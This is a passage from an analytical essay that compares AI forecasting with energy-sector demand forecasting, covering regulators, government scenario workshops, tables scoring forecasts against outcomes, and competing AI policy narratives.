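Outsiders struggle to check the models in both fields. Göke and colleagues report that open-source code has become standard for new energy models, but the clients who commission scenarios rarely pay for the documentation outsiders need. Utilities' forecasts are harder to examine. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, complained that utilities used widely varying standards and that even the stricter ones did not reveal how they decided which projects to include. PJM kept one area's measured demand secret because it came from a single customer. Cotra's report and the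 AI 2027 supplements are more open, since anyone can change a number in them and see how the forecast date changes.

The most important difference is that an energy regulator can overrule companies and reject plans. Ohio's regulator imposed the tariff over the objections of four of the world's largest companies. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that in October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM, rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large customers. The Commission objected that PJM's way of cutting off data centres that didn't bring new power plants with them intruded on the states' powers and seemed discriminatory. It could stop the plan without ruling on whether the demand forecast was right.

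The same commission had told PJM in June to revise its rules. One aim of the order, quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*, was to "deter speculative or duplicative requests". PJM and other grid operators answered in November. PJM wants to study new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

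Regulators have this power because households can't switch grids if theirs builds too much. Investors who doubt an AI company's forecast can decline to invest, so no official has to approve its training budget. A regulator examines the company's forecast mainly when the company wants something that other people would have to pay for, such as a power line.

Utilities also have less control than AI companies over whether their forecasts come true. AEP profits from selling electricity, as EDF did in France, but it can't make people want more AI. It asked for the tariff that shrank its pipeline, perhaps because it feared building lines that nobody would use. OpenAI, by contrast, set the date for its research intern, built the intern and announced that it had succeeded.

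### Sets of AI scenarios for governments

Some AI forecasters work more like energy planners and give officials several futures to plan for. The closest example is the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the set of five scenarios for European policymakers mentioned earlier. It starts from two questions: whether AI that automates research will make progress much faster or progress will level off, and whether one developer will dominate or many will compete. It then adds other factors and gives each scenario two endings, ten in all.

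Each scenario comes with a list of assumptions. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, and investors lose patience, and by late 2026 progress has slowed even further. Events have clearly gone differently, but one wrong scenario doesn't make the set a failure, because its writers meant it to cover a range. However, five futures this different will nearly always include one that looks roughly right, so the set is almost impossible to score.

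The writers also make their own predictions. They say a future without disruption is unlikely, since even today's AI would change work and culture if everyone adopted it. That claim doesn't depend on any of the five scenarios, and a policymaker who reads only the summary could reasonably take it as a forecast.

Canada's government was more directly involved in a set of scenarios about national security. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the results. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed scenarios from a background paper they had received beforehand, so they were responding to futures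 the organisers had already worked out.

The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are in the lead. They chose five futures for 2030:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | AI stays near its current level and becomes easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious precipice | AI is advanced but falls short of AGI | People gradually lose power |
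| Hypercompetition | Two or more actors control superintelligence | War |
| Hyperpower | One actor controls superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody can control it | Human extinction |

Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030. The organisers picked scenarios that would reveal neglected dangers, not ones that were equally likely, but a hurried reader might conclude that the experts gave superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance. Göke and colleagues think users of energy scenarios make a similar mistake when they treat explorative scenarios as predictions. The risk may be greater with the AI scenarios, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves also warn that AGI could be only one or two years away.

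The workshop's rules barred participants from revealing who said what. This lets an intelligence official speak freely, but readers can't tell whether a claim about timelines came from an independent researcher or an AI company employee. The description of the fastest path also borrows Amodei's phrase about a "country of geniuses". Göke and colleagues warn that when energy researchers build on established scenarios, any bias carries over into the new ones, and the same could happen here.

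Other official bodies have produced similar work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list a 2024 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, among earlier examples. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints.

There is little evidence that governments have acted on any of these sets. The Centre for Future Generations reported briefings to its funder, but no decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call theirs "simply a starting point" for discussion. They note that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the participants or their organisations, so involving a government department didn't commit that department to anything.

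Energy regulators often commission scenarios because they already have a decision to make. In September 2026 the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission published a study of future supply and demand that it had ordered from the consultancy Synapse. The commission said the study would inform its own policy and that of the state's legislators and governor, who have to deal with rising bills now. By contrast, the Canadian workshop's most ambitious recommendation, to prevent anyone in the world from building uncontrollable superintelligence, depends mostly on the US and Chinese governments.

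## Does a good forecasting record bring influence?

PJM has to buy power-plant capacity to match its own forecast. In most of the other cases, forecasters had to persuade someone, and it is much harder to show that they succeeded. In the table below, "documented" means the decision-maker's rules, records or statements show that the forecast contributed to the decision. "Plausible" means the timing and content fit, but something else could explain the decision. "Asserted" means somebody has claimed an influence without evidence of this kind.

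| Story-maker | Story-taker | Source of credibility | Internal coherence | Expectations shared? | Accuracy so far | Decision | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Governments, investors | Long-established publisher | High | Widely | Solar far too low | Too little solar investment | Asserted |
| EDF | French government | Sole holder of data and models | High | Among planners | Demand too high | Size of nuclear programme | Plausible |
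| Karnofsky, 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Talks with trusted researchers | A probability, not a story | Inside the organisation | Probably too cautious | AI risk as a priority | Documented |
| Cotra, 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Long, open calculation | High | Only partly | Median looks 20 years late | Choice of AI grants | Asserted |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Control over the work | Loose definition | Inside the company | Met by its own definition | Focus on a "research intern" | Plausible |
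| Aschenbrenner | His own fund | Graphs, insider standing | High | By some investors | Good on computing, wrong on open models | Bets on AI suppliers | Documented |
| Aschenbrenner | US-China Commission | The same | High | Idea already circulating | No such project yet | "Manhattan Project" proposal | Asserted |
| Citrini | Share traders | Plot, research-note format | One weak step | For a few days | Too early to judge | Selling named companies | Plausible |
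| AI 2027's authors | US officials, donors | Detail, past record, resignation | High | No, readers drew opposite lessons | 70–90% of predicted pace | Grants; no official act named | Plausible for donors, asserted for officials |
| AI executives, Bengio | European Commission | Office and expertise | Too vague to tell | Inside the Commission | Depends on definition | Call for a flexible budget | Documented as an argument, not as a cause |
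| AI-risk writers | White House | Expertise, later incidents | Varies | No | Partly borne out | Accord of September 2026 | Asserted; incidents fit better |
| Utilities | PJM | Contracts, deposits | Duplicate projects | By rule | 5% low for one summer | Capacity purchases | Documented |

Only three rows have documented influence without a qualification. Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner acted on their own forecasts, and PJM followed its rules for using the utilities' figures. None of the three shows an outsider changing a decision-maker's mind with a story, the kind of case that would best support Beckert. The closest example is Karnofsky's reliance on three researchers he already trusted. Officials and investors rarely write down what persuaded them, so the missing evidence doesn't prove that stories had no effect.

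The table is also a biased sample, because it includes only forecasts that people acted on or were thought to have acted on. Many coherent, well-presented forecasts must have been ignored, and a fair test of credibility would have to include them.

### What the scores look like

The best recent evidence on AI forecasts comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

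| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
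| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests and badly on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting value. But even tripling the true starting value of about $6.4 billion, the fast end of the growth rates many of them mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for the coding test but only 58% of the time for revenue.

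People who expected machines that outperform humans by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Cotra came third, although her 2020 report had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

A good record on other subjects hasn't helped much in forecasting AI either. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on the topics and others superforecasters, who had outstanding results in earlier forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching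 gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters overestimated the progress of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was about 10,000. Accuracy on these short-term questions was also unrelated to whether forecasters thought AI or anything else was likely to wipe out humanity.

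The institute also runs a panel that forecasts AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, an even chance by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with 2047 as their median year. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so they thought AGI by that year was less likely than not.

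These dates are decades later than the AI 2027 team's, and the difference in definitions explains only part of the gap. The panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress on nearer questions. In April and May, the median expert predicted that the best model's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview while the survey was still open. The same experts predicted that the horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months. This casts doubt on their forecasts for the next few years, but the tournament's results suggest that near-term errors are a weak guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

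### Scoring the executives

Nobody seems to have scored AI executives' predictions systematically, though *2025 in AI predictions* is an informal attempt. It grades Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It also rejects Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, on the grounds that the number of lines is the wrong measure. Most of the graded predictions overestimated AI progress, whereas the tournament's forecasters had underestimated it. The post acknowledges that overestimates may be more common in its sample only because people who expect dramatic progress make more memorable predictions.

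Marking predictions right or wrong also hides near misses. One person in the same collection predicted that an openly released model comparable to OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter. The post calls the prediction false but close, though a plain tally would count it the same as one that missed by ten years.

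The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the events looked beforehand. The AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links daily news to claims by Altman, Amodei and others, including the one about code. An official who wanted to check an executive's record could start there, but each executive has made too few precise predictions for the result to mean much.

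### Who gets a hearing

Nobody appears to have measured whether people cite or consult AI forecasters with better records more often. A researcher could do this by scoring a group of forecasters, publishing the scores, and counting how often officials and journalists quoted each forecaster before and after publication. The first obstacle is getting the scores. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute was still waiting to find out which of its panellists were most accurate.

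Evidence from other subjects is discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions. According to CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), the only consistent difference he found between better and worse forecasters was fame, and the famous ones did worse. In an article for Project Syndicate, Tetlock described a hopeful view, that competition for media space weeds out poor forecasters, and a sceptical one, that editors cater to what their audience already believes.

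In an experiment reported in *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who proved inaccurate got low credibility ratings. When accuracy is hard to check, however, people fall back on confidence, according to the abstract of *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, which seems to be an earlier version of the same research. Anyone can easily check a forecast of next year's test scores, but checking a forecast of AGI in 2035 means waiting until 2035, so a confident speaker has an advantage whatever her record.

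A speaker can also avoid having a forecasting record. FutureSearch observed that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and generally don't update the ones they do make. Kokotajlo made specific predictions and updated them, and a White House adviser complained angrily that he had changed his mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists an estimate from Samotsvety, a team of skilled forecasters, of about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. But when the European Commission had to name its sources, it named three chief executives and a famous professor.

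The cases are too mixed to support a general rule about whether a good forecasting record brings influence. AI 2027 advertised Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, but the Swiss utilities didn't seem to check past accuracy, and Karnofsky trusted his friends for their knowledge of the technology.

Even a good forecaster's predictions sometimes don't help with a decision. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report mostly drafted by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether her policy would make it 10% or 30%. They recommend asking forecasters what would happen under each policy she is considering.

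Even a forecast's date may have little influence on its own. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang in which participants read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more anxious about automation but hardly changed when they expected job losses or what they wanted the government to do. Beckert's theory predicts this result if participants didn't find the dates credible. Telling some participants how accurate the forecaster had been would test whether records matter.

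### Three roles for accuracy

People can know a forecaster's past record before they decide, and treat it as a credential. As events unfold, they can compare the forecast with the results so far and change their plans. Only the forecast's accuracy about the outcome they are betting on is unavailable when they decide, because they learn it afterwards. The claim that forecasts steer decisions by being credible rather than accurate can therefore be true of accuracy about that outcome, but false of the forecaster's past record and the forecast's accuracy so far.

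A short forecasting record is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Suppose a careful forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, while a bluffer's come true half the time. If each makes ten such predictions, the careful forecaster has a 65% chance of getting at least seven right, and the bluffer has a 17% chance. Someone who started out thinking a forecaster was equally likely to be either one should be about 79% sure it was the careful one after seeing seven or more correct predictions. That helps in judging the next forecast if the question resembles the last ten, but a question about AGI may not. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record on AGI itself, because it hasn't arrived, and that skill at precise short-term questions may not carry over to vague long-term ones.

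Checks made while a forecast is still playing out are more useful, especially when a decision-maker can pay in stages, because she can then act on a less credible forecast. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 200 if a forecast is right and nothing otherwise. If she must pay everything at the start, she should go ahead only if she thinks the forecast is more than 50% likely to be right. Now suppose she can pay 20, see whether the forecast is holding up, and then decide whether to pay the other 80. If the check is reliable, she gains 100 when the forecast is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so the project is worth starting if she thinks the forecast is more than about 17% likely to be right.

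AI companies can do this with training runs, because they can use small runs to predict the loss of a large one. Ohio's utility does it by making data-centre developers sign contracts before it plans for their demand. France couldn't do it as easily with nuclear reactors, which took years to build and were little use half-finished. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose in advance which observations would force a change of plan. For example, if AI systems were doing more than half of AI research, officials would have to reconsider any policy that assumed a long wait for AGI.

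A forecast's eventual accuracy can still affect later decisions if someone writes it down, because it then becomes part of the forecaster's record. But utilities kept reading the IEA's scenarios even though its years of low solar projections were easy to find.

### When other people have to join in

Belief in a forecast can help make it come true when people's investments depend on one another. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry put it into its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments planned around it, though engineers still had to find ways to make the chips. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace.

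The earlier example of two firms assumed that the technology would work. If it works only with probability *q*, which a forecast cannot change, and each firm thinks the other will invest with probability *p*, an investment of 1 that can return 3 has an expected gain of 3*pq* − 1. With *q* at 0.5, a forecast that raises *p* from 0.5 to 1 turns an expected loss of 0.25 into an expected gain of 0.5. With *q* at 0.3, both firms lose money on average even if a forecast makes each certain that the other will invest.

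The selling after Citrini's memo comes closest to a case of people acting only because they expected others to, since traders only had to predict one another's trades correctly. OpenAI's August pause was closer to an independent decision, because the company could slow down whether or not any rival did.

A lasting slowdown needs both shared expectations and an accurate measure of danger. Pachocki's proposal to limit training by loss works only if competitors comply and loss tracks how dangerous a model is. If every company agreed on the wrong measure, they would share a false sense of safety. The agreement might even make the error harder to notice, since no company would be outside it to show what the limit had missed.

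A leader who wants others to join in also has a reason to be accurate. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment with a joint venture whose returns depended on how many people invested. The leader knew more about the returns than the followers did, and often gained more from the followers' investments than the followers themselves. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes held back from recommending investments that might have made them money. AI executives who ask investors to pay for data centres are in a similar position, but their investors will wait much longer than the experiment's participants did to learn their returns.

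### Rival stories that never merged

Göke and colleagues think that energy scenarios help by getting people to expect the same future. In AI policy, contradictory stories seem to coexist in government. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three of them, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless governments build an international "off switch". In his manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen treats technology as the source of nearly everything good and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is more concerned with the people harmed by existing AI, and defends their right to refuse it.

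They find traces of these stories in official policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, based on the assumption that bigger models are more dangerous. Trump's order of January 2025 treated AI development as a race that rules might slow down. Britain's AI Security Institute studies both loss of control over AI, a central fear in the first story, and bias and other present harms that critics like DAIR write about. The institute has evidently taken up two stories whose authors often disagree about what matters.

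But a resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't show that one led to the other. Biden's officials may have chosen a computing threshold because computing power is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. They also use only one text per group, so they can't show how widely each group's members share its views. In the table's terms, the influence is somewhere between "plausible" and "asserted".

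They criticise all three stories as deterministic, because each presents a fixed future that only its own remedy can change. This is a little unfair. "AI will harm us unless we stop it" is a conditional forecast, and writers make it because they think people can still choose. The criticism fits better when a writer rules out every remedy but one.

The rivals may also agree on more than their quarrels suggest. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all describe AI as inevitable and disruptive. The three manifestos also expect AI to change society profoundly. In Washington, Trump and Kokotajlo wanted opposite things, but both treated AI as a technology that could have major consequences. A shared belief that AI matters is enough to attract money and attention but not to settle what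 anyone should do, which may be why Washington could promote data centres and ask for safety audits in the same year.

Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to try out rules, record what AI does and keep revising the rules in response, instead of choosing between the stories. They acknowledge that a government can learn from an accident only if the accident leaves it able to act. Nuclear regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but people who fear superintelligence don't expect a second chance. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and repeated, but they leave open whether that will last.
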